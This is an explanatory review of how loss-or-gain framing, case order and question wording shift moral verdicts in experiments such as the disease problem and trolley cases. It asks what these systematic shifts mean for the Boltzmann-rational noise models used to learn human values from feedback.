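# Order, Framing and Wording Effects in Moral Judgment: Systematic Error and the Noise Model Used to Learn Human Values

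## Moral verdicts as data and the usual model of their errors

People judge the same rescue plan differently depending on whether it is described by the number of people saved or the number who die. If a disease will kill 600 people without intervention and a programme will save exactly 200 of them, then "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" both describe the programme accurately. More people favour the programme when they read the first description than when they read the second.

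Psychologists call this a framing effect, one of several ways in which moral verdicts vary with presentation. A verdict here is a person's stated judgment that an act is right, wrong, permissible or better than another, not what the person would actually do. In a loss-or-gain framing effect, the verdict changes because the same outcomes are described as lives lost instead of lives saved. In an order effect, the verdict on one case changes because of which case the person judged before it. In a wording effect, the verdict changes because the question about the same case has different words or a different form, for instance when one questionnaire asks whether an act is "wrong" and another whether it is "permissible". The literature uses these terms more loosely. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, counts differences of both wording and order as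 framing effects.

Philosophers study these effects because they bear on how far anyone should trust moral intuitions. The effects also matter to machine learning researchers who build systems that estimate what people value from the answers they give. These researchers have to assume something about how the answers go wrong, and they usually treat the errors as random noise that averages out with more data. Whether that assumption is good enough for moral verdicts depends on how large and how regular the effects of presentation are.

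### The disease problem and the trolley cases

A handful of invented cases recur throughout the research. The disease problem comes from Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States is preparing for an unusual disease with a forecast toll of 600 deaths, and to say which of two programmes they would favour. One group of 152 read the following options:

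- Under Programme A, 200 people will be saved.
- Under Programme B, there is a one-third probability that all 600 will be saved and a two-thirds probability that nobody will be.

Another group, of 155, read the same story with the options put in terms of deaths:

- Under Programme C, 400 people will die.
- Under Programme D, the chance that nobody will die is one in three, and the chance that all 600 will die is two in three.

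Programmes C and D are programmes A and B described in different words. The sure programme and the risky one have the same expected result, 200 survivors, so a respondent who cares only about the average number of lives saved has no reason to prefer either. Someone who dislikes gambling with lives has a reason to choose the sure programme, but that reason applies equally to both versions. Tversky and Kahneman compare a change of frame to a change of viewpoint in a landscape, where the taller of two neighbouring mountains should not look shorter than the other just because the observer has moved.

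Later researchers changed the numbers. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave academics a version in which the disease threatens 800 people, the sure programme saves 200, and the risky one has a one-in-four chance of saving everybody. They paired it with a scenario in which a nuclear accident threatens 600 people.

Respondents to the disease problem choose the programme they favour, with no mention of right or wrong, so their answers may not be moral verdicts. Schwitzgebel and Cushman hold that the answer depends on a moral judgment because other people's lives are at stake. Demaree-Cotton was stricter and excluded from her review any study that collected only choices or preferences. Her caution seems sensible for estimating how often moral judgments in particular are wrong, but a system that learns from choices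 between policies would be learning from answers of this kind.

The trolley cases leave no such doubt, because experimenters ask directly for a moral rating. Each case begins with a runaway boxcar or trolley that will kill five people on the track ahead.

In *Switch*, a bystander can divert the vehicle onto a side-track, where it will kill one person instead.

In *Push*, there is no side-track. The bystander stands on a footbridge beside a hiker with a heavy backpack and can save the five only by pushing the hiker into the vehicle's path. The weight stops the vehicle, and the hiker dies.

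In *Drop*, the person on the footbridge is standing on a trapdoor. The bystander pulls a lever that opens it, and the person falls in front of the vehicle and dies, which again saves the five.

One person dies in each case. The death is a side effect of turning the vehicle away in Switch, but it is the means by which the five survive in Drop. The Doctrine of the Double Effect, a long-standing principle in moral philosophy, holds that harming someone as a means is worse than harming someone as a foreseen side effect. The death is a means in both Drop and Push, but the two cases differ in whether the bystander uses bare hands, which makes the pair useful to experimenters.

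The questions that follow the story vary too. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked for a rating from 1 ("extremely morally good") to 7 ("extremely morally bad"). A questionnaire published by MIT OpenCourseWare instead has respondents rate whether the act is permissible, from 1 ("Forbidden") to 7 ("Permissible"). Someone can consistently call an act both bad and permissible, so pooling the two kinds of answer means choosing to treat them as measures of the same thing.

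### Comparing groups and comparing people with themselves

Experimenters can test for an effect of presentation in two ways. In a between-subjects design, such as the original disease problem, different groups see different versions, and a difference between the groups' answers is evidence of an effect. In a within-subjects design, each person sees more than one version, and the experimenter compares that person's answers.

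When two groups see different framings of a case, the difference between their verdicts gives the net effect of the framing and the minimum number of people it affects. Demaree-Cotton gives an invented example in which 90% of respondents call an act right under one frame and 20% under another. She infers that 70 people in every 100 would have answered differently had they seen the other version. That follows if nobody moves against the trend. But suppose 10 of the 100 would call the act wrong under the first frame and right under the second. Then 80 must move with the trend to produce the same percentages, so 90 people would change their answers. Only questioning the same people under both frames can show how many do.

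Repeating a question creates a problem because people remember the earlier version. A respondent may recognise the second version and try to be consistent, or may react against the first, so the second answer reflects the first as well as the new wording. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, or showing each order, frame or wording equally often. Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave every participant one scenario in terms of lives saved and one in terms of deaths, in random order. They compared only the first answers to test the frame between subjects, and compared first answers with second ones to test order.

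### What a value learner needs to know about mistakes

A value learner is a system that estimates what people value, or what is right, from their verdicts or choices. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that engineers can write down goals by hand for simple environments, but for a task such as planning a city they would like the system to infer what people want. In the standard method, the designer specifies a model of how a person with given values would tend to answer, and the system then finds which values would make the observed answers likely.

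To infer values from people's answers, the learner needs a likelihood, a rule that gives the probability of each answer, including mistaken ones, for each possible set of values. If it treated every answer as correct, no set of shared values would fit the data once two respondents disagreed about Switch, or one respondent answered it differently on another day, because the same act would have to be both permissible and impermissible.

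Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, describe a person who smokes every day, wishes to quit, and regrets each cigarette. A model may predict the smoking perfectly and still be wrong about what the smoker values, because it treats a regular failure as a preference. They note that most work in the field allows only for "random noise" in the choice of action, whereas human departures from the ideal are more systematic. Framing effects are among their examples.

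### The Boltzmann-rational likelihood

The most common rule is the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. In its general form, the probability that a person picks an option is proportional to exp(β × value of the option), so better options are exponentially more likely and no option is impossible. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) uses this form to describe many kinds of human feedback with a single model.

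With only two possible answers the formula becomes simple. Let *v* stand for how strongly the judge's own values favour the act, positive if they favour it and negative if they oppose it. Then

P("permissible") = 1 / (1 + exp(−βv))

where β measures how reliable the judge is. At β = 0 the answer is a coin toss whatever the case, and as β grows without limit the judge always answers correctly. At *v* = 0, where the considerations balance, the probability is one half for any β. Some values worked out:

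| | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| *v* = 0.5 (mildly favoured) | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| *v* = 2 (strongly favoured) | 0.88 | 0.998 |

A judge with β = 1 wrongly condemns a mildly favoured act 38% of the time and a strongly favoured one 12% of the time. For the more reliable judge, these error rates fall to 18% and about 0.25%. Mistakes are most common in close cases, which is intuitively right and explains much of the model's appeal.

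In the formula, β and *v* appear only as a product, so we can never work out both from the answers to a single case. For example, a case with *v* = 2 and a judge with β = 1 produce the same answers as a case with *v* = 1 and a judge with β = 2. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) report that researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it at 1, or pick some other fixed value. They show that setting β too high is more dangerous than setting it too low, because it makes the learner overconfident in answers that contain errors. They estimate β by giving people a known goal and observing how well they pursue it. This method seems hard to apply to contested moral cases, which have no agreed answers.

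Economists and psychologists developed this family of models for choices, including bets. Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula in terms of choice, as a description of an agent who settles for options that are good enough on average and is otherwise as unpredictable as possible. A person who calls Push impermissible is judging an act, not choosing an outcome, and may well agree that five survivors are better than one. To apply the model to verdicts, *v* has to stand for moral support for the act rather than the number of lives it saves. The nearest precedent in their survey is feedback by reward and punishment, where a person approves or disapproves of what a robot has done. The formula for that case compares the robot's behaviour with what the person expected, and a verdict could similarly compare an act with a standard of acceptable conduct. This extension is reasonable, but the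 original justification does not automatically apply to it.

### Three assumptions inside the formula

Under the usual model, the answer depends on the case and not on its description. The formula contains *v* and β but no term for wording, frame or position in the questionnaire. In decision theory, the principle that different representations of the same problem should produce the same preference is called invariance. Tversky and Kahneman set it out in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986) and observe that it is so basic that theorists usually assume it without stating it. Loss-or-gain framing effects and wording effects both violate this assumption directly.

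**Errors are symmetric.** When support and opposition are equally strong, a wrong answer is equally likely in either direction. With β = 1, for example, the judge wrongly says "impermissible" 12% of the time if *v* = 2 and wrongly says "permissible" 12% of the time if *v* = −2. A question whose form draws people towards "no" would break this symmetry. Suppose the form lowers every *v* by 0.5, with β still at 1. Without the pull, the error rate would be 27% for acts at both *v* = 1 and *v* = −1. With it, the judge wrongly condemns the acceptable act 38% of the time and wrongly accepts the unacceptable one 18% of the time. A frame that favours one answer has the same effect, so framing and wording effects usually violate symmetry as well as invariance.

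**Answers are independent once the values are fixed.** If a learner knows the values and β, one answer gives it no further information about the next, so it can multiply the probabilities of all the answers together. Jeon and colleagues explicitly state this condition for combining several pieces of feedback. Independence also lets a learner become certain quickly. For example, if a learner is undecided between *v* = 2 and *v* = −2, with β = 1, each "permissible" multiplies the odds in favour of *v* = 2 by about 7.4, and each "impermissible" divides them by the same factor. After eight answers of "permissible" and two of "impermissible", the odds are roughly 160,000 to one.

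Order effects violate independence when one answer influences the next. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, gives the example of Switch and Push, where the verdict on Switch can depend on whether the respondent has already judged Push. If respondents condemn Push and then condemn Switch to be consistent, the second verdict partly repeats the first, and a learner that multiplies the two verdicts' probabilities counts some of the evidence twice. An order effect could also occur without any earlier answer, if reading about Push makes the death in Switch more vivid. The preceding case then acts as part of the description, and invariance fails too.

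Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, identify the independence assumption as the model's main weakness in predicting behaviour. In their example, a person walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. If the model already includes the person's preference for the shorter walk, the four days of route A don't change its prediction, and it confidently predicts route B on the fifth. They propose treating people as choosing a whole policy, a rule for what to do in every situation, so that past mistakes help to predict future ones. The walker's habit is personal, though, and another commuter might just as persistently take a longer route C. Habits that differ from person to person can still cancel across a large group, whereas an effect of presentation pushes many people the same way.

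### Random noise and systematic shift

Suppose someone with an unsteady hand uses a tape measure on a table that is 150 cm long. Single readings typically miss by about 1 cm, as often too long as too short. This error is random noise, and averaging reduces it. The average of 100 readings will typically be within 0.1 cm of the truth, and the average of 10,000 within 0.01 cm. Now suppose the first 2 cm of the tape have broken off and nobody has noticed. Every reading is 2 cm longer than it would have been with an intact tape. The average is about 152 cm with either 100 or 10,000 readings, but the person with 10,000 is far surer of the wrong length. The missing piece of tape produces a systematic shift, a change that goes the same way whenever a given feature is present.

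Verdicts contain noise because respondents misread sentences, hit the wrong key or waver over close cases. They also contain systematic shifts. Wording the disease problem in terms of deaths, for example, moves respondents towards the risky programme each time an experimenter does it. Tversky and Kahneman describe departures from rational choice as "too systematic to be dismissed as random error", and a learner that treats them as random error attributes the shift to people's values. In simulations of learning from several kinds of irrational human, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly modelling people's mistakes as Boltzmann-rational hurt the learner much more than the differences between the kinds of irrationality did.

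A second tape can reveal the fault in the first, but researchers have no comparable check on a moral verdict. To call a shift in verdicts an error, they must first assume that the feature causing it is morally irrelevant. For example, if people judge Push and Drop differently, a philosopher who thinks bodily contact matters morally will see good judgment, while one who thinks it does not will see bias in the same data. Schwitzgebel and Cushman therefore write of "presumably irrelevant" factors, meaning ones that they assume philosophers would not endorse on reflection. The presumption is strong for order and framing, though some researchers dispute it.

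Where the presumption holds, we can detect error without knowing the moral truth. Demaree-Cotton points out that anyone who judges it wrong to turn the trolley is committed to judging it wrong when someone tells the same story in a Scottish accent. If the accent changed the verdict, the two answers would contradict each other, so at least one would be false. The same reasoning applies to a story told once in terms of killing and once in terms of saving. It does not show which answer is false, so a value learner that has detected a shift still has to decide which answer, if either, to treat as correct.

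## Group experiments on loss and gain descriptions

In the original disease problem, 72% of the students who read about lives saved chose the sure programme, compared with 22% of those who read about deaths. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal in several other groups, including university faculty and physicians. Schwitzgebel and Cushman later found that philosophers are susceptible too.

The two groups had opposite majorities, which random noise alone could not produce. Under the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, mistakes pull a majority towards 50% but never past it. If most people really preferred the sure programme, most of each group should have chosen it, however careless they were.

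### Why the direction is predictable

Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal with prospect theory, their model of how people choose between risky options. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, which the wording helps to set. A reader who sees "200 people will be saved" tends to start from 600 deaths and count each survivor as a gain, while one who sees "400 people will die" tends to start from no deaths and count each death as a loss.

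The theory also assumes diminishing sensitivity, meaning that each further unit matters less than the one before. The difference between gaining $10 and gaining $20 feels larger than the difference between $110 and $120, and the same holds for losses. A simple formula with this property raises the size of the gain or loss to a power below 1. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, put the power at 0.88 for choices about money. Borrowing that figure for lives gives the following values for the gain version:

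- 200 people saved for certain: 200^0.88 ≈ 106
- a one-third chance of saving 600: ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 93

Six hundred survivors are three times as many as 200 but feel only about 2.6 times as valuable, so a one-third chance of saving them is worth less than the sure 200. For the loss version, the numbers measure how bad each option feels:

- 400 deaths for certain: 400^0.88 ≈ 195
- a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths: ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 186

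Now the gamble feels less bad, so people take it. Any power between 0 and 1 gives the same ordering, while a power of exactly 1 makes the options tie in both versions. Prospect theory also holds that losses weigh more than equal gains, but this multiplies both options in the loss version by the same factor, so it doesn't change which one people prefer. The calculation leaves out the theory's account of how people distort probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman think people give moderate and high probabilities too little weight, which would strengthen both preferences.

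Taken literally, prospect theory predicts that everybody chooses the sure programme in the gain version and nobody does in the loss version. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, points out that about a quarter of respondents in each group chose otherwise, and that the theory has no model of error to account for them. The Boltzmann-rational likelihood can supply one. If we set β at about 0.07, the sure programme's 13-point advantage in the gain version leads to the observed 72% choosing it. The same β predicts that 34% will choose it in the loss version. Weighting losses about 1.9 times as heavily as gains lowers this to the observed 22%. This fit doesn't test the theory, because two adjustable numbers can easily fit two percentages. It does show that one formula can include both random noise and a systematic shift caused by the wording.

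### A meta-analysis of moral judgments

A single striking experiment is weak evidence about moral judgment in general, so McDonald, Graves and colleagues (2021) statistically combined the results of many studies in a meta-analysis, *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*. They searched 3,613 articles and kept 109, which contain 146 experiments with 49,564 participants.

McDonald and colleagues included a study only if it presented a moral scenario once in positive terms and once in negative terms, with the same expected value in both. The scenario had to concern harm to others, fairness, dishonesty, social duties such as loyalty and obedience, or purity. They left out behaviour in economic games and decisions that affect only the respondent, such as whether to have an operation, but they included medical decisions made on someone else's behalf.

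Their criteria also exclude studies that ask for a choice or preference instead of a moral judgment. But 116 of the 243 effect sizes in one of their main comparisons come from the unmodified disease problem, which asks respondents which programme they would favour. In practice, they treated a choice about other people's lives as a moral judgment. Schwitzgebel and Cushman also do this, but Demaree-Cotton does not.

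The studies used percentages, ratings and other measures, so McDonald and colleagues converted every result to Cohen's *d*. This is the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If people rate an act on a seven-point scale with a standard deviation of one point, and the group that reads about deaths answers half a point higher on average, *d* is 0.5. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. When two options are equally popular overall, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to about 61% of people choosing an option under one wording and 39% under the other.

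A positive *d* meant a shift in the same direction as in the original disease problem. Trolley cases have no gamble, so McDonald and colleagues counted the option that saves more lives as the equivalent of the sure programme. They based this on an earlier experiment rather than on prospect theory. In that experiment, more people agreed to act when the text referred to saving than when it referred to killing.

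The average effect was *d* = 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.57) in between-subjects studies and *d* = 0.67 (0.45 to 0.89) in within-subjects studies. These figures have different denominators, so the larger one doesn't show that framing affects people more when they see both versions. A between-subjects *d* divides the average shift by the spread of people's answers. A within-subjects *d*, as McDonald and colleagues calculate it, divides the shift by the spread of people's changes from one version to the other. The changes often vary less than the answers do, since people who judge one version harshly tend to judge the other harshly too. In the seven-point example, an average shift of half a point gives a *d* of 0.5 if the answers have a standard deviation of 1, and 0.67 if the changes have a standard deviation of 0.75.

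Only 19 of the articles supplied within-subjects results, against 86 with between-subjects designs, so McDonald and colleagues used only the between-subjects results to test what makes the effect larger or smaller:

| Comparison | Average *d* | Statistically significant difference? |
|---|---|---|
| Original disease problem / all other scenarios | 0.55 / 0.46 | Yes |
| Original disease problem / modified versions of it | 0.54 / 0.53 | No |
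| Human lives at risk / no lives at risk | 0.51 / 0.43 | No |
| Students / non-students | 0.52 / 0.46 | No |
| In person / online | 0.50 / 0.50 | No |

Results are similar for students and others, and for laboratory and online samples, which supports generalising across respondents. Generalising across moral questions is much harder, because 85% of the effect sizes come from the original disease problem (116) or from versions that change the number of lives or replace the disease with another catastrophe (91). Only 36 effect sizes cover all other kinds of moral scenario.

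We can roughly estimate the size of the effect in those 36. The average effect is 0.46 across all scenarios except the original, and 0.53 across the modified disease problems among them. If every effect size counted equally, the remaining 36 would average about 0.28. McDonald and colleagues gave more weight to more precise studies, so the true figure could differ, but the overall average of 0.50 probably overstates the effect in moral cases that don't resemble the disease problem.

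McDonald and colleagues also attribute about 80% of the variation among between-subjects results to real differences between studies rather than chance. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 0.10, a standard deviation of about 0.32. If the true effects follow a bell curve around 0.50, about 95% lie between −0.1 and 1.1, and around 6% are below zero. So a researcher who picks a new scenario can expect a shift in the usual direction, but could find one twice as large as the average or none at all.

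### Unpublished studies and the corrected estimate

Journals are more likely to accept a study that finds a clear effect, so an average of published results tends to be too high. This bias is greatest for small studies, which reach statistical significance only when their measured effect is large. McDonald and colleagues looked for it by plotting each effect against its precision. Without bias, the small, imprecise studies should scatter evenly on both sides of the average. But few of them had weak effects, and a conspicuous cluster of results lay along the threshold for significance. McDonald and colleagues suspect that journals rejected weaker results or that researchers adjusted their analyses until their results became significant.

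They then applied a correction called trim-and-fill, which assumes that a complete set of studies would be symmetrical around the true average. It estimates how many studies are missing from the sparse side, fills the gap with mirror images of the unusually strong results from the other side, and recalculates the average. The correction added 93 imaginary studies and reduced *d* from 0.50 to 0.22, with a confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.28. For two equally popular options, the corrected effect is a split of about 55% to 45% instead of 61% to 39%.

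The lower figure depends on the assumption that missing studies explain the lopsided pattern. Small studies might also find larger effects for legitimate reasons, for instance because they used scenarios that bring out the effect strongly. Trim-and-fill can't distinguish these explanations, so it is safer to treat 0.22 as a sign that the published average may be too high than as a measurement of the true effect.

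### Large replications

A replication that reports every sample, whatever the result, avoids the problem. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) gave the disease problem to 6,271 people in 36 samples, in a project that retested 13 well-known findings. They replaced "the United States" with the respondents' own country and dropped the word "Asian" from the original description of the disease. The overall effect was *d* = 0.60, about half of the 1.13 they calculated for the 1981 experiment. The shift was statistically significant in the predicted direction in 31 of the 36 samples and in the opposite direction in none.

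Their result is close to the 0.55 that McDonald and colleagues found for published studies of the disease problem before any correction, and it suggests that 0.22 is too low for that problem. No comparable project exists for the 36 effect sizes from other kinds of scenario, where publication bias could matter more.

Klein and colleagues found no more variation between samples than chance would produce, but most of their samples had fewer than 200 people, which makes moderate differences hard to detect. *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic* (Rachev, Han and colleagues, 2021) had far more data, from 88,181 respondents in 47 countries between March and May 2020. The overall effect was *d* = 0.69, and its size varied substantially between countries. It was slightly larger among people who reported more stress or concern about the virus. The researchers recruited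 through social media, and nearly three-quarters of respondents were women, so the sample does not represent the countries' populations.

Rachev and colleagues also report the effect as 1.24 on the log-odds scale, the scale on which β and *v* operate in the Boltzmann-rational likelihood. If β is 1, changing the wording has the same effect on the answers as changing *v* by 1.24. A change from −0.62 to 0.62, for example, would turn a case that people mildly oppose into one they mildly favour.

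Another pandemic experiment found at most a small effect. In *Life-or-Death Framing of Public-Health Policy in a Pandemic*, Gaines (2025) asked 1,000 Americans in September and October 2020 to imagine being in charge of their state's pandemic policy. In the scenario, lifting all restrictions would cause 600 deaths a week, and participants chose between a sure and a risky way of loosening the rules. The sure option was only about five percentage points more popular in the gain version than in the loss version, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

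The survey gives little support to Gaines's idea that people may think more carefully about a danger they are living through. The gap was larger among respondents who knew someone who had died of COVID, at about 20 points, than among those who did not, although there were too few of them for a firm conclusion. Gaines had also made the arithmetic easier by writing that the sure option would save 200 "of those 600 people". But answers differed more from the original in the loss version, which did not have this phrase. Gaines compared the result with 11 others from the same year, most of which showed effects at least as large as Klein and colleagues had found. The failed replication therefore looks like an exception, and nobody has explained it convincingly.

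### How the shift depends on the details

Gaines also tested a version that mentioned both the deaths and the survivors. The sure option was more popular with this wording than with either the gain or the loss wording, so describing both outcomes does not necessarily produce answers that fall between the two.

The standard disease problem mentions only part of the sure programme's result, either the 200 who live or the 400 who die, but both possible outcomes of the gamble. Earlier researchers, mostly with small samples, had found that the framing effect usually disappears when both options are described completely. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, tested this with 1,697 American adults. Each answered four questions, about a disease, a drought, an investment and a wildfire, and DeKay varied which outcomes the descriptions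 mentioned. The table shows how often people chose the gamble, with the wordings converted to the disease problem's numbers.

| Outcomes mentioned | Gain version | Loss version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard wording | 23.8% | 47.5% |
| Both outcomes of both options | 25.0% | 34.9% |
| Gain: "200 saved" against "⅔ chance that none are saved". Loss: "400 die" against "⅓ chance that none die" | 11.3% | 82.3% |
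| Gain: "400 not saved" against "⅓ chance that 600 are saved". Loss: "200 do not die" against "⅔ chance that 600 die" | 62.0% | 20.7% |

The gap shrinks from about 24 percentage points to 10 when the descriptions are complete. Mentioning only some of the outcomes can widen it to 71 points or reverse it. In the last row, people gamble far more often in the version worded in terms of saving.

Prospect theory can't easily explain these results because it doesn't specify how people value "400 people will not be saved", or what they infer about outcomes that a description omits. A rival theory, the explicated valence account, explains choices by whether each option's description mentions something good, something bad or both. In the standard gain version, the sure option has only a good outcome and the gamble has one of each, so the sure option sounds better. In the third row of the table, one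 option sounds purely good and the other purely bad, which explains the very large gap. The basic account predicts no effect when both descriptions are complete. DeKay could explain the remaining 10 points only with a modified version in which "400 people will not be saved" sounds less bad than "no people will be saved", and had to estimate the size of this difference from the data. Other theorists hold that readers take "200 people" to mean "at least 200", which would make the shift look less like a mistake.

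So experimenters can reliably predict the shift for a familiar wording while still disagreeing about its cause. The disagreement matters when someone writes a new question, because a theory based on reference points and one based on selective mention can lead to different predictions.

Loss wording can also shift choices without reversing the majority. Under the standard loss wording, slightly more than half of DeKay's respondents still chose the sure option. *People conform to social norms when gambling with lives or money* reports a similar pattern. When lives were at stake, participants gambled 18% of the time with gains and 42% with losses. With money, the rates were 27% and 65%. Most people still avoided gambling with lives when facing losses, so the majority verdict alone would not show the 24-point shift.

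In *Probabilities and the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* (2023), DeKay and Garge also found a smaller shift when the gamble's probabilities were extreme, such as 1% or 99%, than when they were moderate. The simple value function from prospect theory predicts the same pattern. With 600 lives at stake, the sure gain beats the gamble by 13 points at a probability of one third, but by only about 2 points at 1% and 0.3 points at 99%.

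DeKay, Rubinchik and colleagues (2022), in *Accelerating Psychological Science With Metastudies*, ran three large sets of very small experiments with 2,338 participants in total. Replacing the sure option with a slightly risky one made the framing effect up to twice as large. This result also contradicts prospect theory, which predicts a smaller effect. A learner that estimated a single frame offset from the standard disease problem would therefore correct too much in cases with extreme probabilities and too little in some cases where neither option is certain.

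## Group experiments on the order of cases, and whether expertise protects

People's moral verdict on a case can also change depending on which case they read before it, even when the wording stays the same. Trolley cases are well suited to testing for these order effects because most people accept diverting the trolley in Switch but reject pushing the hiker in Push, although the outcomes are the same.

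### Harsher verdicts on Switch after Push

In *Influence of Wording and Framing Effects on Moral Intuitions*, Petrinovich and O'Neill (1996) tested wording as well as order. Demaree-Cotton reports that more people agreed with pulling the lever in Switch when it was described as saving the five than when it was described as killing the one, although everyone knew that both would happen. Switch involves no gamble, so prospect theory's explanation of the disease problem doesn't readily apply.

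To test order effects, Petrinovich and O'Neill asked people to rate their agreement with an action from −5 to +5. One group judged Switch first, followed by two medical cases in which a healthy person dies so that five patients can live. Another group judged the same cases in reverse order. Average agreement with diverting the trolley was 2.9 when Switch came first and 1.5 when it came last, while ratings of the medical cases hardly changed. A second experiment used three trolley cases, with Switch at one end of the sequence and Push at the other. Order again affected the verdict on Switch but not on Push.

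Petrinovich and O'Neill missed this in their first experiment because they looked for a combined effect of case, order and whether the question was about acting or not acting, and found none. Wiegmann, Okan and Nagel (2011), in *Order Effects in Moral Judgments*, reanalysed the ratings case by case. They concluded that order affects judgments only of acts that people normally accept, and only when the case directly follows one in which people reject the act. Each of the two experiments had only about 60 participants, and a pattern found in old data needs to be confirmed with new data.

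But other researchers had seen the same thing. Lanteri, Chelini and Rizzello found in 2008 that 94% of people accepted diverting the trolley when they judged Switch first, compared with 78% when they had just judged Push. Acceptance of pushing barely changed, at 46% in one order and 48% in the other. Two other teams found similar shifts in Switch while studying something else, so the pattern is less likely to exist only because researchers were looking for it.

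Wiegmann and colleagues arranged five cases so that each differed only slightly from the next, with Push at one end and Switch at the other. In all five, a runaway train threatens three workers, and a man named Karl can save them, but a stranger will die if he does. Fifty people rated whether Karl should act, from 1 ("not at all") to 6 ("absolutely"). Half started with Push and half with Switch. Another 100 people had each rated a single case, to show how people judge it when they haven't seen the others.

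| Case | Judged alone | Sequence starting with Switch | Sequence starting with Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.95 | 2.16 | 2.16 |
| Trap | 3.40 | 3.24 | 2.12 |
| Redirect | 4.15 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Run Over | 4.40 | 3.84 | 2.52 |
| Switch | 4.45 | 4.08 | 2.68 |

People who started with Switch gave ratings fairly close to those of people who judged each case alone, while people who started with Push gave low ratings throughout. Ratings of Switch differed by 1.4 points between the two orders, a *d* of about 0.95, although with only 25 people in each order the true *d* could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.5. When Switch came first, 68% agreed that Karl should act, and when it came last, 68% disagreed. As with the disease problem, random noise can't explain this reversal of the majority.

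This happened because people kept an initial "no" much more often than an initial "yes". Of the 25 people who started with Push, 20 opposed pushing, and only three of those had changed to approval by the time they reached Switch. Of the 25 who started with Switch, 17 approved of diverting the train, but 11 of those had changed to disapproval by the time they reached Push.

Wiegmann and colleagues suspect that the small steps between cases made the effect unusually strong, because participants never met a case that seemed fundamentally different from the last. They didn't compare small steps with large ones in a single experiment, so this remains a guess.

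On the log-odds scale used by the Boltzmann-rational likelihood, the drop in approval of Switch from 68% to 32% is a shift of about 1.5. That is larger than the shift of 1.24 that Rachev and colleagues found when they changed the wording of the disease problem. But approval of Push was 24% in one order and 20% in the other, a shift of only about 0.2. A designer could try to correct for order by adding a frame offset, a term for the effect of the presentation. The offset would have to depend on which case is being judged and which one came before, so the same number would not work for every case that comes late in a questionnaire.

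### Three explanations of the asymmetry

One explanation is that emotion carries over from one case to the next. Mihailov, Hannikainen and Wiegmann (2023), in *Sacrificing objects instead of persons*, trace this explanation to the psychologist Joshua Greene's dual-process theory, in which quick emotional reactions compete with slower weighing of costs and benefits. The thought of pushing someone to their death arouses strong aversion, and some of it lingers when people then judge Switch. When Switch comes first, it arouses little emotion to carry over to Push.

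Another explanation is that people want to be consistent. Someone who has just rejected pushing one person to save five may feel obliged to reject diverting the trolley too, because the outcomes are identical. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) add, in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, that most people oppose Push more strongly than they approve of Switch, so when they try to make the two verdicts consistent, they adjust the one on Switch.

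The third explanation, from Wiegmann and Waldmann's *Transfer effects between moral dilemmas* (2014), concerns attention and starts from the causal structure of the cases. In Switch, diverting the trolley leads to the rescue and the death separately. If the trolley broke down just after leaving the main track, the people on that track would still be safe and nobody would die. In Push, the act leads to the rescue only through the death.

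A person who has just judged Push is thinking about the path from the act to a death. Switch also contains such a path, so the person focuses on it, and diverting the trolley looks more like killing. A person who judges Switch first is thinking about the path from the act to the rescue. In Push, that path runs through the death, so judging Switch first should not change the verdict on Push.

Wiegmann and Waldmann invented a case called PosPush to distinguish between the explanations. Three people stand in the path of a train, and a fourth stands further down the track. If nobody acts, the train hits the three and their bodies stop it. A bystander can save the three by pushing them off the track, but the train then kills the fourth. PosPush has a single causal chain, as Push does, but in PosPush the rescue comes first and leads to the death.

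People who judged PosPush first gave it an average rating of 4.27 out of 6, almost the same as the 4.40 for Switch when it came first in another experiment by the same researchers. After Push, the average rating was 3.51 for Switch but 4.34 for PosPush. The PosPush experiment had 138 participants, and its data are compatible with a fall of at most about 0.4 points. If aversion simply carried over from one case to the next, the rating of PosPush should have fallen as the rating of Switch did. A general wish to treat cases with equal outcomes alike should also have lowered it, since three people live and one dies in both Push and PosPush.

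The attention theory predicted this result in advance, but the other two theories could explain it after the fact. An emotion theorist could say that bad feelings spread only to cases that arouse no good feelings of their own. A consistency theorist could say that people see an obvious difference between pushing someone to safety and pushing someone to their death.

Wiegmann and Waldmann also tested whether ratings of Switch shift only because people are less sure about it than about Push. They raised the number of people saved to 1,000, which brought the average for Push close to the middle of the scale and moved Switch further from it. If confidence explained the asymmetry, ratings of Push should now have shifted instead. But the average for Switch fell from 4.94 to 3.66 when it came after Push, a larger drop than with three lives at stake. Wiegmann and Okan had already found a drop in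 approval of Switch after Push in *Order Effects in Moral Judgment* (2012), using a version where diverting the trolley would save 100 people.

In a final experiment, Wiegmann and Waldmann asked people to rate each act on a scale from killing (1) to saving (6). The average rating for Switch fell from 3.95 to 3.13 when Push came first, while Push stayed at about 2.5. This fits the attention theory well, although people might also call an act killing because they have already decided it is wrong.

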